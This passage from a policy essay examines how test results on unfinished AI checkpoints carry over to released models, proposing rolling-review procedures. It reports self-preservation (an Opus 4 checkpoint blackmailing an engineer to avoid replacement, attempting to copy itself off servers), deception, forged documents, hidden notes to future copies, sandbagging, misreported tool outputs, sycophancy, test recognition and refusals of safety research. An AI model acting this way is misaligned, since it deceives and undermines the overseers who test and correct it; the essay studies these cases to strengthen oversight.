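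If a capability test during pre-training finds a dangerous capability in a checkpoint, that remains a reason for stronger protection, but a reassuring result goes out of date as training continues. Such results can still help a reviewer decide what to examine. For example, if a model's skill in biology has risen much faster than predicted, testers can prepare harder biology tests before the final model arrives.

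Under this objection, behaviour tests from post-training don't count as evidence about the final model, but the records from that stage remain valid. If the developer found cheating in March and corrected the grading system that caused it, the reviewer can use that record in June to decide what to test for again.

A safeguard that runs as separate software, such as a filter, has its own fingerprint and can stay the same while the model changes, so earlier attempts to break it remain informative. They are not conclusive, because a more capable model might express dangerous content in ways the filter misses. When developers train a model to refuse harmful requests, the safeguard is part of the weights and any further training could weaken it, so testers would have to repeat their attacks on the final model.

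The final batch avoids the problem at the time of the verdict because the hash identifies one exact set of weights, but the problem returns after release. If the company keeps the weights on its own servers, it can file a new hash with every change. If it publishes the weights, however, anyone can produce versions that no reviewer has seen, so reviewers have to allow for such versions when they give their verdict.

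Carpenter and Ezell also give a reason to begin review early. They write that an unreleased model is dangerous if someone steals its weights, whereas a failed drug can sit on a shelf with little risk that anyone will steal and use it. They ask whether regulators should therefore have to approve some development activities, such as a large training run. EMA's form of rolling review would not be enough for this, because interim opinions do not stop development. A reviewer who found weak security before training, or a dangerous capability halfway through, would need a separate power to pause the work, like the FDA's power to put a clinical trial on hold.

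## Whether a test of an unfinished model holds for the finished one

A dangerous ability that testers find in a checkpoint will probably still be there in the final model. If they look for one and find nothing, they have learned little about the final model, because it will have had more training.

Developers train models to be more capable, and most of their dangerous abilities are uses of general skills. A model that can find software flaws for a defender can also find them for an attacker. Later training can reduce an ability by accident, or the developer can teach the model to refuse certain requests. But refusal usually hides an ability without removing it, so anyone who gets past the refusal can still use it. A checkpoint's abilities are therefore close to a minimum for the final model's.

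A model's behaviour, meaning what it tends to do rather than what it can do, can get better or worse as training continues. Developers try to train out deception and sabotage and often succeed, so a bad test result may be out of date by release. A good result can go out of date just as easily, because developers can also instil bad habits without noticing, for instance by rewarding a model for passing automatic checks that it has learned to cheat.

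### Ability across the checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6

Developers publish many of their test results in a system card, a report that accompanies a model's release. In the card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, Anthropic describes testing several checkpoints for abilities that could contribute to a catastrophe. Some had ordinary safety training, and others were "helpful-only" versions without it, so that refusals would not lower the scores. Anthropic also tested the version it planned to release.

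Later checkpoints did not always score higher than earlier ones. Some checkpoints did better on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tasks, and others on cyberattacks or on working without supervision. Anthropic therefore used the best score any checkpoint reached. A rolling review could adopt the same rule, so that a new batch of evidence could raise the estimate of a model's abilities but never lower it.

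This rule overstates ability a little, because the best of several scores is partly due to luck. If six equally able checkpoints had scores with equally large random errors, the best score would be about 1.3 standard errors too high on average. Overstating ability is a fairly harmless mistake in a safety test.

Anthropic also looked for tasks on which ability appeared to fall during training, since scores might drop if a model started sandbagging partway through. Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test, perhaps to avoid the restrictions that a high score would bring. Anthropic had enough data to compare checkpoints on about 200 tasks. It flagged a task if an earlier checkpoint's 30th-percentile score was higher than a later checkpoint's 70th-percentile score.

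Eight tasks met that condition:

- On three chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear tasks, later checkpoints refused more often. The helpful-only version did not refuse and scored highly.
- On two related AI research tasks, scores were already near the maximum and cheating could inflate them. Even the worst checkpoint did well.
- On one cyber task, Anthropic blamed a quirk that appeared only when the model had a short working context.
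- On two more chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear tasks, refusals were rare and Anthropic had no clear explanation. After a brief look it put the drop down to harmless variation.

Ability did not clearly fall on about 96% of the tasks, and three of the eight falls were refusals that left the ability intact. This supports treating a dangerous ability in a checkpoint as a lasting warning. But the evidence comes from one model and its own developer, and such a strict comparison would miss small declines. Anthropic also had another model grade 1,000 test transcripts for signs of sandbagging and found no explicit case. It conceded that subtle sandbagging, which the tested model never mentions in its reasoning, could easily go undetected.

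### Why a clean result goes out of date

In June 2026 METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model generally did better than an early checkpoint of its predecessor, Claude Mythos Preview, and solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested could solve. METR had hoped the tasks would give a quick upper limit on the model's abilities, but they were too easy. A tester who had used the Preview checkpoint to judge which tasks were out of reach would have been wrong about the next model.

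Biology results have also changed quickly. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a trial from the Mythos 5.2 system card in which teams of experts wrote research reports with the model's help. Graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to produce the same work without it. The estimate for Claude Opus 5.5, whose system card had appeared seven weeks earlier, was 8.4 days. These are separate models, not checkpoints of one, so the jump may be larger than any within a single training run. It is still a reason not to rely for long on a finding that a model gives little help.

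METR's evaluation of Mythos 5.2 contains results of both kinds. METR (2026) published it on 9 November, the same day as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), but had made its observations by 23 September, on a version it elsewhere calls "Model 3 Early". It concluded that the model was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It also thought, with some uncertainty, that the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development.

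Any training in the seven weeks before release could hardly have undone the substantial step, but it could have weakened the reassuring conclusion about automation. METR addressed this partly by referring readers to a later assessment, for which Anthropic gave it much more internal information.

A model can also appear to gain ability when its weights have not changed. In one automated test, Opus 4.6 performed more than twice as well with an experimental scaffold as with Anthropic's standard one. None of the 16 employees Anthropic surveyed believed the model could fully replace an entry-level researcher with the scaffolds available then or soon, but some thought it could with sufficiently powerful ones. A matching hash would prove that the weights were identical, but testers with a better scaffold could still overturn an earlier clean result.

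Outside testers are more likely to miss an ability because they usually have less access. Charnock and colleagues distinguish black-box access, which only lets testers send requests and read the answers, from white-box access, which lets them examine the model's internal workings and fine-tune it. They argue that testers with deeper access miss fewer dangerous abilities.

An early start would help even if every early result had to be repeated. Testers could use the checkpoints to build tools, fix failed tests and find the prompts that work best, then spend the final weeks running the tests. Some tools still work after the model is trained further. Anthropic's researchers trained one tool for reading Opus 4.6's internal workings on a single checkpoint and confirmed that it worked about as well on others. A second tool, built from an early checkpoint, still gave useful explanations when they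 applied it to later ones.

### Apollo Research's warning about Claude Opus 4

The best-known bad result from an unfinished model involves Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025. Anthropic had hired Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, to look for sabotage in an early checkpoint. Apollo placed the checkpoint in invented situations where deceiving people would help it reach a goal.

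According to Anthropic's system card, Apollo found that the checkpoint used strategic deception more than any other frontier model Apollo had studied. The checkpoint sometimes kept up the deception when Apollo asked follow-up questions. It forged legal documents, left hidden notes for future copies of itself and tried to write computer worms, all to undermine its developers' intentions. It could also deliberately underperform when it learned that a high score would lead to its withdrawal.

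Apollo thought these efforts would probably have failed in practice, and that the checkpoint was not capable enough to cause a catastrophe through them. But the checkpoint schemed so often that Apollo advised against deploying it "either internally or externally".

Anthropic had seen much the same behaviour itself. It attributed most of this behaviour to a fault that made the checkpoint far too willing to obey harmful system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer or business customer gives a model. Most of Apollo's tests used system prompts that told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", and none used an ordinary prompt asking for a helpful and honest assistant. Anthropic also considered the scenarios artificial, with company names such as "SocialMedia Co.", but called the increase in the behaviour over an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, highly concerning.

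While investigating, Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. It restored the data, but did not think that the omission was the sole cause, and it needed several other changes to its training methods. The later tests had mixed results:

| Behaviour | Early checkpoints | Final Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Obeying prompts to deceive users, for example by selling sham medical products | In almost every case | Back to the much lower level of earlier Claude models |
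| Continuing an attempt, already under way, to copy itself off Anthropic's servers | Present | Still largely present, because Anthropic added a remedy only very late |
| Giving harmful answers after an attacker writes the start of the reply | A serious weakness | Slightly worse than earlier models |
| Stating its own goals | A wide range, from silly to malicious | Mostly harmless, with occasional oddities |
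| Repeating details from a fictional scenario about a deceptive AI | Sometimes | Largely but not completely gone |
| Strategic deception in Apollo's tests | More than in any model Apollo had studied | Not tested |

The last row shows the main weakness. Anthropic had no results for the final model on Apollo's tests. It judged from its own automated audit, which included similar scenarios, that the final model would now behave roughly like other models already in use. One contributor to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, called the choice not to bring Apollo back strange, but was much harsher about companies that neither admit such risks nor take reasonable precautions.

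Anthropic's judgement may well have been right, since the company had identified a plausible cause, changed the training, and measured a large improvement in how the model handled harmful prompts. But the causes were only partly known, and the final model could still behave badly in extreme scenarios. In one, the model learned that an engineer who was about to replace it was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of attempts, even when the emails it was given stated that the replacement shared its values. Anthropic had designed the scenario so that the model's only options were blackmail or accepting replacement.

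Apollo could have settled the question by running the same tests on the final model. In a rolling review, Apollo's warning would have stayed on the list of open questions until someone ran them. The early test was still useful because Anthropic got the results while there was time to change the model. If Apollo had tested only the final version, Anthropic might have had to delay the release or ship the model with the fault.

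### What further training does to safeguards

The Opus 4 fault came partly from data that Anthropic had left out, but adding data can also cause problems. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that models trained on one narrow task, such as writing insecure code, could become misaligned much more broadly. Anthropic cites this result in connection with a small fault in Opus 4.6. When a software tool gave the model a wrong or surprising answer, the model sometimes reported the answer it had expected instead. In one example, the tool returned 492, but the model reported that the tool had returned 491, the correct answer.

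Tools for examining the model's internals suggested that it then represented this report as deceptive. Anthropic had no evidence that the habit spread to other kinds of deception, but called such a spread at least a theoretical concern. A reviewer who had tested for deception before the habit developed would have had no reason to test again.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives a more general reason to expect such effects. A model's refusals depend on the same weights as its skills, so training that rewards user satisfaction could gradually weaken those refusals. Many people who argue with a refusal have a legitimate purpose and are happier when the model then complies. The article gives no measurements to support this argument.

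Successive models can improve on some safety measures and decline on others. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model handled long conversations about biological weapons better than Claude Opus 5, but handled those about surveillance and influence operations worse. It was also slightly less likely to respond safely to single harmful requests, mainly those about illegal drugs and similar substances. The two models were similar on most other measures of this kind. An overall finding of similar safety can hide a decline in one area, so a reviewer would need to compare versions subject by subject.

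Later checkpoints of Opus 4.6 declined three dangerous tasks that earlier ones had attempted. Refusals of harmless work can also change. The UK AI Security Institute found that an early checkpoint refused to help with 26% of safety research tasks, compared with 60% for Opus 4.5 and 62% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Some properties probably change slowly enough for a late checkpoint to stand in for the final model. Anthropic tested whether Opus 4.6 hid information in its written reasoning, for instance through word choice or punctuation. Its researchers took the reasoning from 11,000 mathematics problems and had another model paraphrase it, which would have destroyed most hidden information. They trained one copy of the base model on the original reasoning and another on the paraphrases. The two copies did about equally well on a mathematics test, so hidden information had probably not been helping.

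This experiment was expensive, and Anthropic ran it on a checkpoint rather than the final model. It expected the same result from the final model because hidden reasoning would develop gradually, if at all, and most of the reward-based training was already over. This argument is reasonable because it is based on both the expected speed of change and the amount of training left. It would be much weaker for a checkpoint from the middle of training, and it would not apply to refusals, which a short round of fine-tuning can change.

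### When a model recognises the test

A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in real use. This makes any behaviour test harder to interpret, and comparing two checkpoints harder still.

The UK AI Security Institute had three working days with its early checkpoint of Opus 4.6. It looked for attempts to sabotage AI safety research and found none, as Anthropic reports in the system card. The institute also measured how well the model recognised its tests:

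| | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6, early checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned being tested, without a prompt to do so | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Picked the test out of two conversations | 62% | 72% | 80% |
| Recognised a single conversation as a test | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |

The checkpoint's output mentioned tests less often than earlier models' output did, but the checkpoint was better at identifying tests. Someone who counted only these mentions would have concluded that the problem was shrinking.

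Apollo Research received one checkpoint of the same model on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later. It found no flagrant misbehaviour, but the model often said during the tests that it was being evaluated. Apollo gave no formal assessment because it decided that it could learn little without substantial further experiments, which would have taken a long time. The institute saw a very different rate of such remarks, probably because it used different tests.

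Newer models recognise tests more often. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that Claude Sonnet 5 remarked openly on being tested significantly more often than earlier models, although the effects on its behaviour had been modest. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) compares figures based on models' internal workings. A grader linked signs of test recognition to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema complains that Anthropic barely estimated how far this recognition changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or in which direction.

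These percentages compare finished models, so they only suggest what happens within one training run. If models also tend to recognise tests more often as training goes on, a drop in bad behaviour between two checkpoints could mean either that the model had improved or that it had become better at recognising the test. Testing an early checkpoint might then give a better picture of how it behaves outside tests, but the model will change before release.

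Anthropic tried to separate the two explanations in Opus 4.6. Its researchers recorded the model's internal activity on pairs of prompts, one indicating a test and the other not, and used the differences to find patterns associated with tests. They then weakened these patterns while the model worked. Weakening one of them moderately increased misaligned behaviour in automated audits, to a rate above the ordinary rates of Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 but below that of Sonnet 4.5. Weakening the others, or random patterns used as controls, had much smaller effects.

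The result suggests that ordinary tests made Opus 4.6 look somewhat safer than it was. Anthropic offered another possible explanation, that the model recognises misuse partly by wondering whether a request is a test, and so would do the same in real use. Either way, testers could repeat the experiment on an early checkpoint and on the final model. If behaviour improved between the two even with the model's recognition of tests weakened, they could be more confident that the improvement was real.

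### What clean trials and repeated tests can prove

Even a perfectly designed test sets only a limited bound on how often a model fails. Suppose a tester runs *n* independent trials on a checkpoint and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of that clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large.

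The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 clean trials, the bound is 3/300, or 1%. A rate just under 1% would still mean nearly 10,000 failures in a million uses. The tester would need 30,000 clean trials to lower the bound to one in 10,000.

The bound applies only to the checkpoint tested. If the developer trains the model further, the tester cannot count those 300 trials toward the final model without assuming that the failure rate has not risen. Repeating the test on the final model with 60 trials and no failures would by itself give a bound of 5%. The earlier trials can lower this bound only if there is separate evidence that the failure rate stayed the same.

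The trials must also be independent and resemble real use. Running each of ten prompts thirty times gives 300 trials, but they may provide little more information than ten trials if the model nearly always gives the same answer to the same prompt. And if the model recognises the tests, the bound applies to its behaviour in tests and may not hold in real use.

When Anthropic searched for sandbagging in Opus 4.6, it sampled 1,000 transcripts from a mix of the final model, a helpful-only version and two partly trained checkpoints. Finding no explicit sandbagging in the sample would put an upper bound of 0.3% on its rate across the mix. If each of the four had supplied a quarter of the transcripts, the final model's 250 would support a bound of only 1.2% for that model. Both bounds assume that the grader would have noticed every case.

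Repeated testing also makes a false alarm more likely. Suppose a test wrongly flags a harmless checkpoint 5% of the time, and testers run it on six harmless checkpoints. If the results are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%.

Checkpoints from one training run are not independent, because each develops from the one before and testers often reuse the same questions. A badly worded question that makes one checkpoint look dangerous will probably do the same to the next. When results tend to agree, the chance of at least one false alarm is below 26%, and it would be 5% if all six results always agreed. But false alarms also tend to repeat, so a second alarm from the same test is weaker confirmation than it seems.

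Clean results have the same weakness. If poor prompts fail to reveal an ability in one checkpoint, they may fail in all six, so six clean results could provide little more evidence than one.

Testers could make each test stricter, much as Pfizer's statisticians did for the interim analyses of its vaccine trial. A false-alarm rate of 0.83% per test would keep the total for six tests at or below 5%, however closely the checkpoints were related. But stricter tests would be more likely to miss a real danger. For a safety review, it seems better to keep the more sensitive test and check each alarm with fresh questions. If the second test were independent and also had a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of both wrongly flagging a given checkpoint would be 0.25%, or about 1.5% across six checkpoints. An occasional false alarm on the first test would delay the developer by a few days.

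### What carries over, and what would bridge the gap

Bridging evidence for a vaccine can be simple when the developer knows which property to compare, such as the share of intact mRNA in Pfizer-BioNTech's batches. No single measurement does this for an AI model, so each kind of evidence must be bridged separately. The kinds are listed below from most to least durable. This order is a judgement based on the cases above.

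| Evidence from a checkpoint | How well it carries over | Bridging evidence for the final model |
|---|---|---|
| Records of training data and of errors in training | Very well, since later training does not change what has already happened | A log of everything the developer added or changed afterwards |
| A dangerous ability that testers found | Well | None to justify precautions; to show that the ability has gone, a full retest without refusals |
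| Test tools and methods | Fairly well | A check that they still work on a sample of the final model's outputs |
| Absence of a property that develops slowly, from a late checkpoint | Fairly well if little training remains | The amount and type of training left, and a small repeat |
| Attacks on a separate filter | Partly | The most successful old attacks, and new ones, using the final model's outputs |
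| Bad behaviour that testers found | Partly, as a fault to look for again | The same tests, preferably by the same testers, and an account of what the developer changed |
| Good behaviour, including refusals | Poorly | Enough new trials to support the required bound, with a measure of test recognition |
| Failure to find a dangerous ability | Poorly | A full retest with the best available elicitation |

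The first row has an example from Opus 4. Anthropic found that the model's pre-training data included about 150,000 public transcripts from an experiment on deceptive AI, without the instructions that explained the fictional setting. Later training largely stopped the model from reciting details of the story, but Anthropic could no longer rely on tests based on that experiment because the model had seen the material. A reviewer who had learned about the transcripts early could have chosen different tests for the final model.

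The institute's check on Opus 4.6 is a good example of a bridge for behaviour. The institute tested an early checkpoint and later confirmed that its conclusions appeared to hold for the final model. The system card reports this without separate figures for the two versions, so readers have to rely on the institute's judgement that the results were close.

Developers also bridge from one released model to the next. When Anthropic updated Opus 4 to version 4.1 in August 2025, it repeated tests of harmful requests, bias, misuse of the model as an agent, alignment and cheating, and reported the results in its *System Card Addendum* (2025). This is more than the table requires for some kinds of evidence, but Anthropic already had a complete set of results for a finished predecessor. Anthropic's pilot risk report (2025) has sections on Opus 4's continuity with earlier models and on applying the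 report to newer ones.

Arguments from continuity assume that models change gradually. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses experience with earlier models as part of its case that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely. It also lists among its limitations that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Either problem would also undermine an argument that a checkpoint's test results hold for the finished model.

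Public use can also support a claim of continuity between released models. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 and wrote that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A reviewer of a model still in training would not have this evidence.

These bridges all assume that the finished model has fixed weights, and some future models may not. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes models that would keep learning from their users after release, so the version in use after six months would differ from the one that testers examined. In January 2026 it wrote that such learning had not yet reached frontier models at scale. Its suggestions include a log of what the model learns and a limit on how far the model may drift from the tested version, with an automatic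 retest if it exceeds that limit. To apply the limit, a reviewer would need a measure of drift that reflects safety, and no mature method exists.

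## What to do when a late result contradicts an earlier sign-off

EMA could revise its view of a batch of vaccine data fairly easily, because no doctor could give anyone the vaccine based on an interim opinion. An AI developer, however, could act on an interim sign-off months before the final verdict, citing a reassuring test from the middle of training to justify light safeguards, ordinary security or letting its staff work with the model. If a later test contradicts the reassuring one, the reviewer has to address every decision the developer has since based on it.

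No regulator or company appears to have published a procedure for this. The proposal below draws on EMA's list of open questions, the structure of safety cases and lessons from the few AI cases on record.

### What each sign-off should record

Most of the work has to happen before anything goes wrong. A reviewer who accepts a batch would write down:

- that the sign-off is provisional and lapses unless someone confirms it for the final model
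- the exact claim that the evidence supports
- the hash of the checkpoint, and the tools, settings and time the testers had
- the results that would cancel the sign-off
- the other sign-offs it depends on

The claim in a sign-off should be narrow enough for a test to contradict. "The model poses little cyber risk" is too vague, since a developer can defend it against almost any single result. "With these tools, this checkpoint solved 3 of 40 hacking tasks" leaves much less room for argument.

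Developers will probably resist naming the results that would cancel a sign-off, but there are precedents. The EU Code of Practice asks companies to describe, in their report on a model, the foreseeable conditions under which their justification for accepting its risks would no longer hold. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) give a more concrete example in *Safety cases for frontier AI*. Their imaginary developer allows a margin for a year of improvements in prompts and scaffolding, and for further training on the order of 10% of the computing power used in pre-training. Once the model has used up that margin, the developer must prepare a new safety case. If the same margin applied to a checkpoint from halfway through pre-training, the remaining training would exceed it long before the run ended, so the checkpoint's clean results would lapse even if no later test found a problem.

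Outside reviewers have already started to limit and revise their conclusions in this way. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) says that Anthropic meant its 2025 assessment of sabotage risk to apply to future models too, but only within a specified scope. In May 2026, METR (2026) updated its review of part of Anthropic's February risk report because it expected the company to change the report. METR published both versions, listed the differences, and promised to update the review again if Anthropic's final changes materially affected its opinion.

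### From suspension to a decision

When a late result contradicts an earlier sign-off, the reviewer suspends the sign-off and everything that depends on it, so that nobody can use them to justify a new decision. The next step is to find out why the two results disagree. Further training may have changed the model, the testers may have improved their tools, or one of the tests may have been faulty. To separate these explanations, testers can run the earlier and later versions of the model with both the old and new tools, then repeat the test with new questions. If the old tools were too weak, every other clean result they produced is also suspect.

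Bridging evidence is enough when the change is small and testers know what to compare, such as when the developer has compressed the weights and must show that a filter still works. If a result looks faulty or out of date, testers should repeat the whole test. Restricted release suits a danger that depends on who has the model, such as a skill that helps both defenders and attackers. If the model could do harm during development, or the developer can't yet explain what went wrong, the work should stop. Late findings on four COVID-19 products led to a similar range of responses, from a manufacturing fix to a refusal.

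A reviewer may need more than one of these responses. A short halt is often a sensible first step, since the developer can lift it within days if the late result turns out to be a false alarm.

### An invented example: a late jump in cyber ability

In this invented example, testers give a checkpoint 40 tasks that involve finding and exploiting software flaws in March, halfway through training. It solves three. The reviewer signs off on the claim that the model has little cyber ability, and records that a score of 11 or more by any later version would cancel the sign-off. A model with a true success rate of 15%, twice the checkpoint's, would reach 11 by luck only about 3% of the time.

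The reviewer then approves a light filter, which blocks requests for ready-made malware and lets most other security questions through. The company also gets approval for 2,000 employees to use the model on its ordinary network.

In June the final model solves 26 of the 40 tasks. The testers have better tools by then, so they run all four combinations:

| | March tools | June tools |
|---|---|---|
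| Halfway checkpoint | 3 of 40 | 9 of 40 |
| Final model | 18 of 40 | 26 of 40 |

Training explains most of the rise, because the final model does far better than the checkpoint with either set of tools. But the March tools also missed two thirds of what the checkpoint could do. The final model solves 25 of 40 new tasks, so its improvement is unlikely to come simply from having seen the original answers in training.

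| Sign-off | Based on | After the June result | What must be redone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering of biological data | Samples of removed and kept data | Stands | Nothing |
| Record of a grading fault in training | Training logs | Stands | Nothing |
| Little cyber ability | March test | Falls | A test with harder tasks, to find the upper limit |
| Security of the weights | Forecast of modest cyber ability | Falls | An inspection that assumes more capable thieves |
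| Cyber filter | Attack test, and little cyber ability | Falls | A stricter filter and new attacks on it |
| Use by 2,000 employees | Little cyber ability, and the filter | Falls | A new decision, and a search of past activity |
| Little biological ability | Test with the March tools | Suspended | A test of the final model with the June tools |

The biology result is suspended because the testers used the same weak tools, although nobody has found anything wrong with it. A reviewer who traced dependencies only by subject would have missed this connection.

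In April, skilled attackers needed 12 hours to get past the filter. That was acceptable when the model behind it could solve three tasks, but not once the model could solve 26. The reviewer has to withdraw the filter's approval but can keep the 12-hour measurement, which was accurate.

The company therefore stops general use by employees and keeps a small team working on the model in an isolated environment. Once the weights' security passes its new inspection, the company gives selected outside security teams access so that they can fix flaws before attackers find them. It delays general release until the stricter filter is in place.

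### What dynamic safety cases can do

Seven sign-offs fit in one table, but a real model's safety case may contain hundreds of claims. Buhl and colleagues describe a safety case as having objectives, arguments that the system meets them, evidence for those arguments, and a scope within which the case holds. Under this approach, a system counts as unsafe unless the developer makes a convincing argument that it is safe.

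A dynamic safety case is one that the developer updates as the evidence changes. Cârlan and colleagues proposed software for this in *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), drawing on work with self-driving cars. The developer ties claims to measurable indicators with set limits. If a measurement exceeds its limit, the software flags the claim it supported, then any claims that depend on that claim. In the invented example, after a score of 26 the software would have flagged the claim that the model had little cyber ability, then the dependent claims about the filter, the security of the weights and internal use.

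The software would do the tracing and keep track of versions, but it could not find an unrecorded dependency, such as the shared tools behind the biology result, or choose between a retest and a halt. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists further obstacles, including too much incoming evidence, the difficulty of revising an argument automatically when a model's behaviour changes, and the lack of common standards. Critics of safety cases in general say they can give a false sense of assurance. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners consider them effective.

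Anthropic's August 2026 risk report has some of the necessary structure, although the company publishes these reports at intervals rather than updating them continuously. Anthropic divides its argument about misalignment into eight main claims, and the third relies partly on its experience with earlier models. A reviewer can therefore see that a late discovery about an old model would weaken the case for its successors by undermining the third claim.

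### What developers have done so far

The clearest case of a developer withdrawing a released model after missing a warning is OpenAI's withdrawal of an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions.

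OpenAI said that its standard tests and a trial with a small number of users had looked good, but that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company had no release test for sycophancy, so it had only this vague warning to weigh against the good results. It released the model, and later called this the wrong decision. A likely cause of the sycophancy was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had limited flattery.

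OpenAI said afterwards that it would treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release even when the evidence was qualitative. In a rolling review, reviewers would have added the testers' concerns to the list of open questions, and someone would have had to resolve them before release. That might have been enough, since a test for flattery is not hard to build once someone asks for it.

OpenAI acted faster on another model, Astra, in August 2026. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) announced on 7 August that, after a few days of tests, the company could not rule out "Critical" cyber ability, the top level in its safety policy. A model can reach this level by building working exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help (Constantin, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, 2026). All OpenAI's earlier models had stayed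 one level lower.

Before confirming the Critical rating, OpenAI isolated its test environments, restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, and halted any work on the model that didn't meet the new controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would stay slow until the required safeguards were in place. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the company would limit access to the strongest cyber tools and release a more widely available version later.

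OpenAI responded with a partial halt, then repeated tests, then a restricted release. It has not described any earlier clearance of Astra that the August tests overturned, so this case is better evidence about how to respond to a late result than about how to cancel a sign-off.

According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a personal blog, Anthropic revised its earlier rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons after disclosing an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a filter that detects dangerous requests. The revised rating was still no higher than "low". Retesting the model's abilities would not have revealed the problem, which was in a safeguard that the company had thought was working. A sign-off on a safeguard should therefore name a regular check that it is switched on.

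### Anthropic's six-week delay in November 2026

Anthropic's best-known delay was not a case of a late result contradicting an earlier sign-off. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security before training the next generation of models, and it wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the protection of the weights. Amodei wrote that the delay was not due to any safety or security incident, or to a credible concern that one had occurred.

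No account of Anthropic's pretraining delay mentions an earlier clearance that the company reversed. Anthropic raised its standard and postponed a run that had not begun. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, adds that the company moved more than 100 technical employees to projects such as alignment. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pre-training and would have spent the time on post-training anyway, which outsiders can't easily check.

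*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) described the six weeks as a delay to a model's release, but the passage itself refers to pre-training. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) also reported a delay to training. Johnson quotes Amodei on two separate delays that are closer to a failed review. Anthropic paused the general release of new models because its misuse classifiers were not yet good enough for them, and it limited the internal use of one model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. Amodei did not mention an earlier approval in either case.

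A review procedure would have to specify whether a new standard cancels sign-offs given under the old one. If it always did, developers could never rely on a sign-off, and reviewers might hesitate to raise the standard. A reasonable rule would apply the new standard starting with the next model, unless reviewers raised it because of evidence that the current model is more dangerous than previously thought.

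### Conclusions that lapse as models improve

Some sign-offs go out of date even if every test behind them was sound. In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR assessed Anthropic's argument that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They also called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

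The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto it, but made no redactions.

If a model is safe mainly because it can't do much damage, every gain in ability is a reason to review its safety again. The October conclusion concerned models that existed on 15 July. On 9 November, less than three weeks after the review appeared, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2, a substantially more capable model. The release did not prove the reviewers wrong about the July models, but their main reason might not apply to the new one, so someone had to check.

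Such checks can be slow. METR's later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers a different section of the same report and draws on much more internal data, appeared on 5 November. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. If they had, outsiders learned of it almost four months late.

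The EU Code of Practice contains the nearest existing duty to reopen a conclusion. A company that has signed the Code must update its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the risks has been "materially undermined". Examples include further post-training or new tools that change what the model can do, a serious incident or near miss, and new findings that cast doubt on earlier tests. If the company plans to make such a change itself, it must finish the new assessment and update the report before the changed version reaches the market. Companies must also generally update the reports on their most capable models every six months.

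If the risks are no longer acceptable, the Code's options include restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. These duties are sensible but start too late for a rolling review, because a company's report on a model is due only at release. If a test during training contradicts an earlier one, the company has no duty to update anything.

### When the model is already in use

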